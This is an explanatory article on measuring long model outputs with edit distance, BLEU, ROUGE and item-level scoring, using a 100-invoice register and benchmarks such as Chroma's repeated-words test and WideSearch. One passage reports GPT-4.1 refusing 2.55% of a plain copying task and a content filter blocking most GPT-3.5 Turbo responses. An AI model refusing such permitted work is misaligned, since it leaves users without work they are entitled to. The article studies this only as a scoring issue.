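This output has the same positional accuracy as the coin tosses, but its edit score is 0.99 and theirs is about 0.7. Which metric is appropriate depends on how the output will be used. If someone notices the missing label, they can fix the list with one keystroke, and the edit score is a good measure of that effort. If the labels go straight into a dataset, half of them are wrong. Counting the labels would reveal the omission, unless the model also added an extra label at the end. The list would then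 have 100 labels again and score 0.98, but the dataset would be just as bad.

When a model leaves one label out of a bare list, every later label is matched to the wrong text. If each label carries the number of its text, the omission affects only one item. The edit-distance score is nearly the same in both cases, so a bare list also needs to be checked position by position.

### Running time on long outputs

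The table for two texts of lengths n and m has about n × m cells, so doubling the length of both texts quadruples the work. Bilardi and Schimd measured about 4.7 nanoseconds per cell on one processor core. At that speed, the invoice register takes around 0.02 seconds, but an output of 500,000 characters (roughly 128,000 tokens of English) takes about 20 minutes. Memory is less of a problem because the program can compute the distance while storing only one row at a time.

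Faster exact methods exist. One by Myers packs many cells into a machine word and processes them together, which could cut the 20 minutes to well under one. Another takes time proportional to n + d², where d is the edit distance, so it is very fast when the output is close to the reference. For 500,000 characters with 1,000 edits, it takes about 1.5 million steps instead of 250 billion. Comparing words or lines instead of characters also shrinks the table. No exact algorithm can do substantially better than quadratic time in the worst case unless the strong exponential time hypothesis, a widely used conjecture in complexity theory, is false.

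Theorists have also developed approximations of edit distance, but these are too coarse for grading. The method by Andoni and colleagues runs in nearly linear time, but its answer can be off by a factor that grows as a power of log n. Later algorithms keep the error within a constant factor. If an algorithm may overstate the distance by a factor of three, a true score of 0.99 could come out as 0.97, and a true score of 0.80 as 0.40. For model outputs, a fast exact method is usually better.

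### The repeated-words test

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) uses edit distance to score long outputs in one of its experiments. The model had to exactly copy a text that repeated one word many times, with a single different word somewhere in the sequence. In one version, "apples" appeared once among many copies of "apple". Chroma makes a vector database, which is used to retrieve relevant text, so the company benefits if models struggle with long inputs, as The Decoder's *yet another study finds that overloading llms with information leads to worse results* points out.

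Chroma used seven pairs of words and 12 text lengths between 25 and 10,000 words. It placed the odd word at different positions in the text, which produced 1,090 prompts for each pair. The tests included models from the Claude, GPT, Gemini and Qwen families. Chroma turned off randomness in word choice and disabled reasoning or kept it to the minimum. The task was equally simple at every length, so any decline in performance would have to come from the added text.

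Scores fell with length for all models, but the pattern varied. When the text had between 50 and 250 words, GPT-4 Turbo often repeated the common word until it hit the output limit. It got the count about right at 500 words and wrote too few words beyond that. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced words that weren't in the input, typically from 500 to 750 words onwards, and in one 10,000-word case it went from "orange" to what looked like a web address about Orange County. Claude Opus 4's score fell most slowly among the Claude models, although the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher than the newer ones up to its limit of 8,192 output tokens. Models were most likely to place the odd word correctly when it came early in the text.

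The edit score alone could not have shown that last result. A text of 10,000 words, all "apple" except for one "apples", has 60,000 characters. A model that writes "apple" throughout gets the only distinctive word wrong and still scores 0.99998. Chroma therefore separately recorded whether the odd word was present and in the right position, and how many words the output had. The falling edit scores must come mostly from larger failures, such as missing passages, endless repetition and unrelated text.

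Chroma reports a "normalized Levenshtein distance" without naming the divisor. The choice affects the curves because Chroma generally allowed outputs up to twice as long as the input. A model that repeats the word until it reaches that limit adds about as much text as the reference contains. Its similarity score is about 0.5 if the divisor is the length of the longer text, 0 if it is the length of the reference, and 0.67 if it is the sum of the two lengths.

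Chroma also left out cases where a model did not attempt the task. It dropped GPT-3.5 Turbo because a content filter had stopped 60% of its responses. GPT-4.1 refused 2.55% of the tasks, typically at lengths of around 2,500 words or more. If nearly all of these refusals were among the prompts at the four longest lengths, it refused about 7% of those prompts. Counting refusals as zero would make its score decline more steeply with length.

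The experiment is good evidence that the models of 2024 and 2025 could fail at plain copying over long stretches, but it can't show how current models would do. It also doesn't show whether length itself causes the failures or whether early errors lead to later ones. Newer tests by Amit and colleagues and by Kutomanov went further by checking the parts of an answer separately. Between them, they distinguished the effect of earlier errors from the effect of length, and cases where a model wrote the wrong words from cases where it lost its place in the text. A single edit-distance score would have combined all of these.

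## What do BLEU and ROUGE measure in a long output?

BLEU and ROUGE count the words and short word sequences that two texts share, mostly regardless of where in the texts they occur. A sequence of n consecutive words is called an n-gram, so "Lee UK May" is a 3-gram. BLEU dates from 2002 and ROUGE from 2004, but both remain common. Of the 113 papers covered by *Natural Language Generation in Healthcare* (2025), a review of medical text generation, 74 used ROUGE and 60 used BLEU.

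### The formulas

Papineni and colleagues (2002), in *BLEU*, wanted a cheap substitute for human judges of machine translation. They designed the score for a whole test set of sentences, each with one or more human translations as references. Its main ingredient is clipped precision, the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference:

p_n = Σ min(count in output, count in reference) / Σ count in output

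The sums run over all distinct n-grams in the output. The minimum stops repetition from earning credit. If a system translates a sentence as "the the the the the the the" and the reference is "the cat is on the mat", every word of the output occurs in the reference, but the clipped precision is 2/7. With several references, each n-gram's count is capped at its highest count in any one of them.

BLEU combines the precisions for one to four words and multiplies the result by a brevity penalty, BP:

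BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BLEU's brevity penalty (BP) is 1 when the output's word count c is at least the reference's word count r, and e^(1−r/c) otherwise. Without it, a system could score well by writing only a few words likely to match the reference. Overlong outputs need no separate penalty because surplus words lower the precision.

*ROUGE* (Lin, 2004) is a family of scores for summaries, where it matters how much of the reference the summary covers. ROUGE-N therefore measures recall, dividing the clipped matches by the number of n-grams in the reference. Current software also computes precision and F1. ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence. If this subsequence is l words long, the output c words and the reference r words, then precision is l/c, recall is l/r and F1 is 2l/(c + r). This F1 equals word-level edit similarity when substitutions aren't allowed.

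Researchers often multiply both scores by 100.

### The invoice register again

The table gives the scores for the five versions of the 100-invoice register. The calculations split the text into words at spaces, use F1 for ROUGE, and assume no accidental matches, such as a wrong amount that equals the amount on another invoice.

| Output | BLEU | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: one wrong digit | 99.5 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
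| B: one record missing | 98.7 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| C: halves swapped | 99.7 | 100 | 50 |
| D: all amounts wrong | 44.4 | 80 | 80 |
| E: commas in all amounts | 44.4 | 80 | 80 |

In A, the wrong amount causes a mismatch in one 1-gram, two 2-grams, three 3-grams and four 4-grams, or 2.5 on average. One wrong word in an output of W words therefore lowers BLEU by about 2.5/W, which is 5 points for a register of ten invoices, 0.5 for 100 and 0.1 for 500. As with edit similarity, the same payment error lowers the score less in a longer output.

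All the words in B are right, and the gap lowers BLEU by only 0.3 points by putting words together that are not adjacent in the register. The brevity penalty, e^(1−500/495), lowers it by another point. This penalty grows quickly when more is missing. If a model stops halfway through the register, BLEU is about 37 and ROUGE-1 is 67. If it writes the whole register twice, BLEU is about 50 and ROUGE-1 is again 67.

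Swapping the halves in C leaves every word in place within its record. The only new n-grams are those that cross the join, so BLEU and ROUGE-1 hardly change. ROUGE-L falls to 50 because a common subsequence must keep the original order, so it can include only one of the two halves. Extra words between matching words do little harm to ROUGE-L, but large blocks that change places lower it far more than the other two scores. *AgenticIE* (2025), which extracts data from regulatory documents, nevertheless recommends ROUGE-L for long fields, partly on the grounds that it handles reordered content.

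In D, every fifth word is an amount, and every amount is wrong. Of the 499 2-grams, 300 contain no amount, as do 200 of the 498 3-grams and 100 of the 497 4-grams. The precisions for 1-grams to 4-grams are therefore about 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and their geometric mean is 0.444. E gets the same scores although its amounts are right, because "1,200" and "1200" count as different words. Telling D and E apart requires normalising the text or comparing the amounts record by record.

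*On the Evaluation of Neural Code Summarization* (2021) quotes a guide that rates BLEU scores of 40 to 50 as high-quality translations. D's score falls in that range. A translator can often replace one word in five and keep the meaning, but in the register that word is the amount of money, so replacing it makes the entry wrong.

ROUGE-1 also treats the whole output as a bag of words, so it can't detect correct values attached to the wrong items. If a model reads all 100 amounts correctly but attaches each one to the wrong invoice, its ROUGE-1 is 100. Its BLEU is about 47, because the amounts appear next to the wrong words. ROUGE-1 is also 100 if a reference list has 50 yeses and 50 noes and the model gets every label wrong.

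BLEU also gives high scores to wrong lists when there are few distinct labels. By a rough calculation, two random lists of 100 yes/no labels have a BLEU of about 87, and two lists of 1,000 have about 96. Yes and no can form only 16 different 4-grams, and each occurs about equally often in a long random list, regardless of which text each label belongs to. As such lists grow, edit similarity levels off but BLEU approaches 100, even though about half of the labels are still wrong.

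### Free text with one reference

Some batch-level outputs contain free text, such as 100 product descriptions or a table with a column of comments. BLEU can be close to zero for these outputs even when they are good. Suppose a paraphrase shares half of its words with the reference, 15% of its 2-grams, 4% of its 3-grams and 1% of its 4-grams. Its BLEU is 7 out of 100. Because the formula multiplies these precisions, a text with no matching 4-grams scores zero, however many words it shares with the reference.

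*WILSON* (Alfasly, Uegami et al., 2026) tested a model that describes images of tissue samples, and compared its descriptions with text by pathologists. On 50 images from a public collection, the model had the highest BLEU of three models, at 0.9 out of 100, and a ROUGE-1 of 21.4. Five pathologists rated the three models on two other collections and gave this one the highest average on both, 5.8 and 4.6 out of 10. These ratings are middling and concern different images, but a BLEU of 0.9 alone would suggest that the descriptions were worthless.

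The metrics ranked the models sensibly despite the low scores, and Alfasly and colleagues take the agreement with the pathologists as support for the automated metrics. The size of the differences is less reliable. On images from the Mayo Clinic, the model's ROUGE-1 was 37.1 against 23.1 for the closest competitor, PRISM2, while the pathologists' ratings were 5.8 and 5.4, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model had been adapted to Mayo Clinic data and PRISM2 had not, so part of the model's lead in ROUGE may reflect adaptation to the hospital's writing style.

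More references raise the score because they give the output more wordings to match. Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, scored one English–Finnish translation system at 22.04 with one reference and 25.25 with two. Systems reached the high 40s on older Arabic and Chinese test sets, which had four references. Most batch-level outputs have only one reference.

### Templates and the template baseline

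Fixed formats cause the opposite problem, because field names, brackets and stock phrases repeat in every record and a model gets credit for each correct copy. *Structure-BiEval* (2026) tested how well models produce structured data. On tables, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi-k2-thinking all had a ROUGE-1 between 96 and 97. The paper reports that BLEU and ROUGE often failed to penalise outputs with an invalid structure, because most of the words still matched.

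The invoice register shows how large the effect can be. Suppose each record is written in JSON, a common data format that repeats the field names:

`{"invoice": "017", "customer": "Lee", "country": "UK", "month": "May", "amount": 1200}`

BLEU's standard tokeniser, 13a, treats each quotation mark, colon and brace as a separate word. The record then has 40 words, counting the comma before the next record, and only five are values. If all five values are wrong in every record, the precisions are 35/40, 30/40, 25/40 and 20/40, and BLEU is 67. An output with no correct values therefore scores higher than most good translations. The BLEU score of output D, where only the amounts are wrong, rises from 44 to 94.

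The template baseline, s₀, is the score of an output that has the right fixed format but wrong values. An evaluator can construct it by filling the reference's format with placeholders and scoring the result like any other output. The rescaled score is

(s − s₀) / (1 − s₀)

with both scores on a scale from 0 to 1. It is 0 for an empty template and 1 for a perfect output, and it is negative for an output that scores below the template. This is how it works for output D. ROUGE-1 ignores punctuation here, so a JSON record has ten words, of which five are field names.

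| Metric and format | Template baseline | Score of D | Rescaled score of D |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1, plain lines | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| ROUGE-1, JSON | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| BLEU, plain lines | 0 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| BLEU, JSON | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.81 |

Rescaling completely removes the effect of the format on ROUGE-1, because the rescaled score is the share of values that match, which is four out of five in both formats. Rescaled BLEU still depends on the format. In plain lines, a wrong amount also keeps n-grams that contain correct values from matching, while in JSON it mostly affects n-grams made of punctuation and field names. Rescaled BLEU scores are therefore comparable only between outputs in the same format.

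The baseline also depends on what the model had to work out. If the prompt already listed the invoice numbers, customers, countries and months, and the model only had to add the amounts, those four fields belong to the template. D is then the baseline, so its rescaled score is 0. In plain lines, an output with half of the amounts right has a ROUGE-1 of 0.90, which rescales to 0.50, and a BLEU of 0.74, which rescales to 0.54. For lists with few distinct labels, shuffled labels make a better baseline than placeholders because their score includes the credit a model would get by guessing.

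Rescaling can't help when BLEU misses an error entirely. In the JSON record above, the span from "customer" to "Lee" is five words long, counting punctuation, and BLEU compares sequences of at most four words. No n-gram therefore contains both a customer's name and its field name, let alone the invoice number. If a model gave every invoice the wrong customer but used each name the right number of times, BLEU would still be 100. The same error would lower the score sharply if the records were written as plain lines.

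A more direct remedy is to leave the template out of the comparison. *Template Gap Reconstruction for Shell Output Simulation with Small Language Models* (2026) concerns models that imitate command-line responses, which consist largely of fixed text. It reports one set of scores for the complete response and another for only the parts the model had to generate, so that correct boilerplate can't offset errors in the rest. *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026) partly does this for JSON by dropping a field that merely repeats the input. It also strips whitespace, normalises numbers stored as text, and sorts the keys alphabetically, since a different key order would otherwise lower the scores.

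The same problem arises with code, because unrelated programs share a lot of boilerplate. *Can Code Evaluation Metrics Detect Code Plagiarism?* (2026) explains that CrystalBLEU, a version of BLEU, removes the most frequent n-grams before comparing, which reduces similarity due to shared templates. CrystalBLEU's developers recommend removing the top 500, though they found that anything from 100 to 1,000 worked well for Java and C++. *David vs. Goliath* (2025), a comparison of models that write code for driving simulations, follows their recommendation. On batch-level outputs, the method can remove too much. It would remove the field names from the JSON register, but probably also common values such as "UK", and it would remove everything from a list of yes/no labels.

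### One long text or many short ones

Papineni and colleagues defined BLEU over a whole corpus. It adds up the n-gram matches and totals from all sentences before computing the four precisions and a single brevity penalty. Sentence-level BLEU instead scores each sentence separately and averages the scores over the test set. Either method can treat a batch-level output as one long text or as many short ones, and this choice can greatly change the result.

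Output D has one wrong word per record, and so does a variant in which all the amounts are right but all the countries are wrong.

| How the evaluator splits the register | BLEU, all amounts wrong | BLEU, all countries wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One text of 500 words | 44 | 44 |
| 100 lines, counts added up | 67 | 3 |
| 100 lines, scores averaged | 67 | 30 |

When the register is scored as one text, n-grams run across line breaks. "May 1200 018 Kim" counts as a correct 4-gram, although it joins the end of one invoice to the start of the next. The wrong words are five words apart whether each line has a wrong amount or a wrong country, so the scores are equal. When each line is scored as a separate text, the score depends on where the error is. A wrong amount at the end of a line leaves four correct words in a row, but a wrong country in the middle leaves only two on either side, so no 3-gram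 or 4-gram matches in any line and plain BLEU is zero.

The scores of 3 and 30 come from smoothing, which replaces zero counts with small positive ones. The common exponential method counts half a match for the first n-gram length without any matches, a quarter for the next, and so on. Half a match out of the three 3-grams in one line is a much larger fraction than half a match out of the 300 in the whole register, so the averaged score is ten times the pooled one.

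Very short items are also a problem for BLEU. A one-word label has no 2-grams, so even a correct label scores zero if the calculation requires all four n-gram lengths. *YESciEval* (2025) gives missing 4-grams as a reason for low BLEU scores on short answers to scientific questions. In *TABQAWORLD* (2026), a study of questions about tables, ROUGE showed a similar pattern to accuracy but BLEU was much less consistent, which the paper attributes partly to the short reference answers. The usual fix is an option called effective order, which leaves out the lengths that don't apply. Hugging Face, whose library many researchers use for scoring, recommends it for sentence-level BLEU, but it is off by default.

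Pooling also changes how much each output contributes to a test set's score. If a test set has one table of 500 invoices, where all the amounts are wrong, and 49 error-free tables of ten invoices each, the average of the 50 BLEU scores is 99. Adding up the n-gram counts from all the tables before computing BLEU gives about 73, because the large table contains half of all the words. The average estimates the quality of a typical table, while the pooled score is closer to that of a typical invoice. Both are valid, but readers can't tell which one a paper used if it reports only "BLEU".

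Researchers have often not said how they computed these scores. *On the Evaluation of Neural Code Summarization* found six variants of BLEU in code summarization papers. Five worked at sentence level and one at corpus level, and they differed in smoothing. *Template Gap Reconstruction for Shell Output Simulation with Small Language Models* reports its settings more fully, stating that its BLEU is an average over records with exponential smoothing and effective order, and that its ROUGE-L is 1 if both texts are empty and 0 if only one is. The rule for empty texts matters in tables with many blank cells.

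### Settings and software

Two programs can give the same output different BLEU scores. Post scored one translation system's output for 12 language pairs, varying how the text was split into words. The differences averaged around one point and reached 1.8 for German to English, more than many of the improvements papers were reporting at the time. Scores can differ even when the text is split the same way. With the standard splitting, ignoring capital letters raised the German–English score by another 1.2 points. For several well-known papers, Post could not determine which settings the researchers had used.

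Post therefore released SacreBLEU, a program that does its own tokenisation and prints a short record of its settings. A current example from SacreBLEU's documentation lists one reference, mixed case, no effective order, 13a tokenisation, exponential smoothing and version 2.0.0. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021), a review of 769 papers, found that researchers often omitted this record and compared scores that came from different tokenisations. The record also doesn't show whether a table was entered as one text or as 100 lines, which matters for long outputs.

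ROUGE had worse problems. *Rogue Scores* (Grusky, 2023) reviewed more than 2,000 papers and concluded that most of the reported scores were impossible to reproduce because the papers left out essential settings. Thousands of papers also used unofficial packages whose programming errors produced incorrect scores.

Many researchers now use Google's *ROUGE score*, directly or indirectly. This Python package aims to replicate the results of Lin's original program. Hugging Face offers a wrapper around it, and Lightning AI's *ROUGE Score* is designed to imitate it. It is good practice to name the package and its options, as *AgenticIE* does in stating that it used stemming, which strips word endings such as the plural "s".

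But even this package has two versions of ROUGE-L. rougeL ignores line breaks and gives output C the 50 in the table above. rougeLsum treats every line as a sentence and compares each line of the reference with all the lines of the output. This matches every invoice to its exact copy, so C scores 100. Lightning AI's implementation returns both by default, so anyone reporting "ROUGE-L" for a table with line breaks needs to name the version they used.

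The package's tokeniser also mishandles numbers. It replaces everything except unaccented Latin letters and digits with spaces. This makes little difference to an English summary, but in output E it splits "1,200" into "1" and "200". The output then has 600 words, of which 400 match, and its ROUGE-1 falls from 80 to 73. E now scores lower than D, even though E's amounts are correct and D's are all wrong. The tokeniser also removes minus signs, so a refund of −1200 counts as a perfect match for a payment of 1200.

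## How can a long output be scored item by item?

An item-level score compares each value with the one it should equal, so unlike BLEU and ROUGE-1, it can distinguish output D, which has wrong amounts, from output E, which has harmless commas. To compute the score, a program parses the output into records and fields, normalises the values, aligns each record with one in the reference, compares the paired values, and combines the results into a number. Each step needs rules, and the choice of rules can change the score as much as the model's errors do.

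### Parsing, and what to do when it fails

WideSearch, the benchmark in which web agents compile tables, gives zero to any response that isn't a readable Markdown table (rows of plain text with vertical bars between the columns). A language model then matches column headings that mean the same thing, and the response also gets zero if its columns still differ from those requested. Singh and colleagues set a response's value scores to zero if a program can't read the JSON or if the JSON breaks the required form.

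These zeros can account for most of the difference between two models. On the text documents in Singh's benchmark, GPT-OSS-20B got 69.3% of the values right and GPT-5.4 got 82.5%. But only 85.8% of GPT-OSS-20B's responses passed the format check, against 99.9% of GPT-5.4's. Dividing accuracy by the pass rate gives about 81% and 83% for the responses that passed, so the two models extracted values almost equally well when the format was right. (If the failed responses concerned harder documents, this calculation flatters GPT-OSS-20B.)

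Scoring an unreadable output as zero is right for someone whose program can't load the file, but it doesn't show a developer what to fix. *LongProc* (Ye, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested models on six tasks with outputs of up to about 8,000 tokens. In one task, the model has to combine four given numbers to reach a target and write out its search. On the longest version, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B solved 51% of the puzzles and Qwen2.5-32B solved 55%. However, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which reasons before it answers, finished only 52% of its responses within its token limit, and 98% of those were right. Qwen2.5-32B finished 78%, and 71% of those were right. With a higher limit, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B might have scored well above Qwen2.5-32B. Both models are old by now, but readers still can't separate wrong answers from unreadable ones when a paper reports a single score without the share of outputs that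 the scorer could read.

The file format also affects the score. If a model stops after 90 of 100 invoices, a program can still read all 90 from a file with one record per line. A JSON array cut off at the same point lacks its closing bracket, so a standard parser rejects all of it. The same content then scores 90% in one format and 0 in the other, unless the evaluator repairs the JSON first.

Evaluators sometimes exclude systems that can't produce the required format. Wong and colleagues had planned to test commercial "deep research" products, but these often returned a long report with several tables rather than the single table requested. They tested the companies' ordinary assistants with web browsing instead.

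### Alignment by position, key or best fit

The simplest alignment compares the first output record with the first reference record, the second with the second, and so on. Alignment by key matches records using a field that identifies them, such as the invoice number. A key can also consist of several fields. Jeong's benchmark Ko-WideSearch includes a table of the winners of two elections in 17 Korean provinces, where identifying one of the 34 rows requires both the province and the election.

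Optimal assignment can match items without a key. A program computes the similarity between every output item and every reference item, then picks the one-to-one pairing with the highest total. The result can differ from always taking the closest pair first. Suppose output item 1 has a similarity of 0.9 to reference item 1 and 0.8 to reference item 2, while output item 2 has similarities of 0.8 and 0.1 to the same two items. Taking the closest pair first gives 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0, because only reference item 2 is left for output item 2. Optimal assignment picks the other pairing, which gives 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6.

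This table shows how many of the 100 invoice records come out entirely right under each method.

| Output | By position | By invoice number | By optimal assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, first record missing | 0 | 99 | 99 |
| B, last record missing | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| C, halves swapped | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| E, amounts compared as written | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E, commas removed first | 100 | 100 | 100 |

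Optimal assignment gives the same results as the invoice numbers here, and neither method helps E without normalisation.

Alignment by key works well unless the model gets a key wrong. If it reads invoice 017 as 117, alignment by key counts one missing record and one extra record, and the four correct values in that line get no credit. Optimal assignment would still pair the line with invoice 017 and count one wrong value. The difference is much larger if the model writes every invoice number in another style, such as "INV-017". Alignment by key then finds no pairs, although 400 of the 500 values are right. To avoid this, WideSearch has a language model match the keys in the output to those in the reference before the program joins the two tables.

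Optimal assignment has the opposite weakness, since it looks for the most favourable pairing. This is harmless for records with several distinctive fields, but it inflates the score for a bare list of labels. As with ROUGE-1, a model that gets every label wrong on a list of 50 yeses and 50 noes scores 100%, because the program can pair each label with an identical one elsewhere in the reference list. Labels chosen by coin toss would score about 96% on average. Bare labels therefore have to be paired by position, or by a number that the model copies from each text.

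Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026), in *ListQA*, used optimal assignment to score lists of facts. The benchmark has 9,045 questions, each with a list of three to ten items as its answer, such as the songs by one singer that were nominated for an award. A program splits the response into items, pairs them with the reference items by word overlap (ROUGE-1), and sends each pair to a language model that judges whether they agree. With 100 items on each side, pairing them first means the model makes 100 judgments instead of the 10,000 needed to check every combination. Judging the whole list at once would take only one judgment, but Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran found that such judgments agreed poorly with people's.

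The word-overlap step paired items correctly 99.7% of the time. That is reassuring for short lists of names, but ListQA didn't test a register with 500 similar records, where there are many more chances for a wrong pairing.

Position should count when a question asks for items in order, as 14.6% of the questions in ListQA do. One of them asks for the first four winners of a video game award, and the example response lists all four but swaps the first two. Optimal assignment gives this response 1.0, while comparison by position gives it 0.5, which is fairer because the order is partly wrong. For questions that ask for an order, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran report a second score based on position.

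### When do two values agree?

After alignment, the program has to decide whether the paired values agree. The Structured Output Benchmark's main metric compares values exactly, so a model that writes "USA" where the reference has "United States" gets no credit, just as if it had named the wrong country. Singh and colleagues list this as a limitation of their metric.

Partial credit for shared words doesn't solve the problem, because it can score a wrong answer above a correct one. Under the benchmark's partial-credit formula, the wrong age range "25 to 35" gets 0.57 against the correct "15 to 35 years", while "USA" gets 0 against "United States". The best model on text documents, GLM-4.7, got 83.0% of the values exactly right and 52.6% of the responses entirely right. Some of the remaining 17% of values may be correct answers worded differently, but we can't tell from either score how many.

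A type-aware comparator applies different rules to different columns. WideSearch assigns each column one of five rules in advance: exact match, numeric match within a tolerance, date match regardless of format, web address match, or judgement by a language model. In the task about 533 concerts, for example, the host country must match exactly after light normalisation, while a language model judges whether the city and venue are the same places as in the reference.

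Jeong's comparator strips thousands separators and units, so that "12,742 km" matches "12742". It compares two dates at the level of detail of the less specific one, and it accepts names and places that partly overlap. Jeong used it both to build the reference tables and to grade the models. An earlier, stricter version had discarded good columns because two sources wrote the same fact differently, and it would also have marked correct answers as wrong.

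Tolerant matching rules accept some errors. If a year matches any date in that year, a model gets full credit for "2024" where the reference has 4 July 2024. A tolerance of 1% makes sense for the diameter of a planet, but for payments it would accept 1,210 in place of 1,200. Partial matching of names could accept "Niger" for "Nigeria" unless it compares whole words. The right tolerance depends on what the column is for, which is a reason to set it separately for each one.

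To estimate how many correct answers the strict rules still rejected, Jeong had GPT-5.4-mini judge whether each name, place or free-text cell marked wrong meant the same as the reference. It accepted 35% of such cells from GPT-5.5 but only 9% of those from K-EXAONE-236B, a much weaker system on this benchmark. When Jeong re-scored nine systems this way, the share of fully correct rows rose by 0.8 to 4.9 points, with the largest gains mostly among the stronger systems. Strict comparison therefore slightly understates the gap between strong and weak models. Jeong kept the fixed rules for the main results because the judge was a small model and shared a developer with some of the systems tested.

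Language-model judges agree well with people on average. In WideSearch, people checked 200 responses cell by cell, and the automatic scoring matched their judgments 97.8% to 98.3% of the time, depending on the judge. In ListQA, the correlation between automatic and human F1 scores was 0.965. But a small rate of disagreement affects an all-or-nothing score much more than an average. The average WideSearch table has about 1,470 cells, so a 2% disagreement rate is about 29 cells per table, and a perfect table fails if the judge marks even one correct cell wrong. The actual effect is probably smaller, because disagreements are likely to cluster in tables with doubtful entries.

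The judge's instructions also need checking. ListQA's instructions, which are based on an older benchmark's, require numbers to match the reference to its last significant figure. Yet one of their examples marks "1.75" as correct for a height of 1.73 m. The example is meant to show that the model may leave out the unit, but it also contradicts the rule about numbers. For amounts, dates and identifiers, a fixed rule is safer and cheaper than a judge.

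### Missing, extra and repeated records

Recall, the share of required records that the model gets right, falls when the model leaves records out, but not when it invents records or writes the same one twice. F1 also penalizes those errors because it combines recall with precision, the share of produced records that are right. It equals twice the number of right records divided by the sum of the number produced and the number required.

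| Output | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: one record wrong | 99% | 99% | 99.0% |
| B: one record missing | 100% | 99% | 99.5% |
| All records right, plus 10 invented ones | 91% | 100% | 95.2% |
| The whole register written twice | 50% | 100% | 66.7% |

F1 penalizes a wrong record twice as much as a missing one, because a wrong record lowers both precision and recall. F1 therefore rewards a model for leaving out a record it is unsure about. This suits a payment run, where a missing payment is usually easier to fix than a wrong one, but it is a poor fit for a search for safety incidents.

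The figure for the repeated register depends on pairing each reference record at most once. If the evaluator only checks whether each output record occurs somewhere in the reference, precision is 100% despite the repetition. The evaluator also needs a rule for conflicting duplicates. If a model lists invoice 017 once with 1200 and once with 1300, counting the better one would reward the model for hedging. Counting neither as right would be stricter and closer to what a user experiences.

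Some scores ignore extra records. The main metric in the Structured Output Benchmark divides the number of correct values by the number of values in the reference, so adding invented records doesn't directly lower it. Extra records do affect a separate metric that compares the structures.

An extra item may be correct. Each ListQA reference comes from a single Wikipedia table, so a correct item missing from that table counts as an error. The judge also has to reject a correct item if the model adds facts that the judge can't confirm from the reference. An audit found errors in eight of 481 reference answers (1.7%), but it checked them against the same Wikipedia tables, so it couldn't detect items missing from those tables.

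Reporting precision and recall alongside F1 helps because F1 alone does not show whether errors come mainly from missing or false entries. In WideSearch, recall was well below precision in all parts of the test, so missing information lowered agents' scores more than false entries did.

### Averages over tables, columns and tasks

A micro average pools all items before computing the score, and a macro average computes a score for each group and then takes the mean. The test set used above for BLEU has one large table with wrong amounts and 49 small tables with no errors. Its macro average over tables is 98%, but only 49.5% of all records are right.

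The groups can also be labels. If 90 of 100 posts are harmless and a model labels all 100 harmless, its accuracy and micro F1 are both 90%. Its F1 is about 95% for the harmless label and 0 for the harmful one, so its macro F1 is about 47%. Macro F1 also has two versions. One averages the groups' F1 scores, and the other averages their precision and recall first, then computes F1 from those averages. If one table has 100% precision and 50% recall and another has the reverse, the first version gives 67% and the second gives 75%.

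The overall ranking in the Structured Output Benchmark shows how much pooling can matter. The benchmark has 5,000 text records, 209 from scanned documents and 115 from meeting transcripts, and it gives more weight to records with complex forms. Text has 93% of the total weight. GPT-5.4 has a pooled value accuracy of 79.8%, but only 18.0% on meetings. Gemma-4-31B ranks tenth, with a pooled accuracy of 77.8%. If the three sources counted equally, it would rank first among the models tested on all three, with about 55% against 52% for GPT-5.4. The separate figures would be more useful to someone who works mainly with scans.

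Averages over tasks can also combine different scoring rules. LongProc uses four:

| Task | Rule |
|---|---|
| Turning a web page into a table | F1 over rows, where every column of a row must match |
| Translating line-by-line descriptions into code | The program must pass all its tests |
| Following a route between cities; tracking what a character in a story believes | The whole written sequence of steps must match |
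| Number puzzles; trip planning | A program checks only the final answer |

Each rule suits its task. For example, many different programs can do the same job, so it makes sense to run the code instead of comparing it with a reference. But only the rule for tables gives partial credit. On the longest versions, GPT-4o had a row F1 of 65.5% on tables, got 34% of the routes entirely right, and got none of the belief sequences right. Ye and colleagues conclude that accuracy falls faster with length on tasks that need reasoning. The scoring must account for part of the difference between tasks, since a few errors lower a table's score only slightly but reduce a belief sequence's score to zero.

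On the longest versions, Gemini 1.5 Pro got 81% of the routes right but only 28% of the belief sequences. Both tasks require the whole sequence to match, so that requirement can't fully explain the low score on belief sequences.

### Results from WideSearch and Ko-WideSearch

In both WideSearch and Ko-WideSearch, agents search the web and fill in a table, and both benchmarks report an "item F1". An item is a cell in WideSearch but the key of a row in Ko-WideSearch, so Ko-WideSearch's item F1 measures only whether the agent found the right set of things to list. Output D's 100 wrong amounts would lower its item F1 under WideSearch's definition but not under Ko-WideSearch's.

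| Score | What has to be right | Output D |
|---|---|---|
| Item F1 in WideSearch | One cell | 80% |
| Item F1 in Ko-WideSearch | The key of a row | 100% |
| Column F1 in Ko-WideSearch | One cell outside the key | 75% |
| Row F1 in both | Every cell of a row | 0% |
| Success in both | The whole table | 0% |

WideSearch has 200 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese. These are some of its results from 2025. The models' results are averages over four runs.

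| System | Success | Row F1 | Item F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, one agent | 2.3% | 31.7% | 57.9% |
| o3, one agent | 4.5% | 34.0% | 52.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, several agents | 3.6% | 38.5% | 62.2% |
| o3, several agents | 5.1% | 37.8% | 57.3% |
| One person | 20.0% | 69.2% | 82.4% |

o3 with several agents had the highest success rate, 5.1%, far below its item F1 of 57.3% because one wrong cell fails a whole table. The human figure of 20% is only a rough guide. Ten people did two tasks each, with any tools they liked, and got four of the 20 tables right. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 44%.

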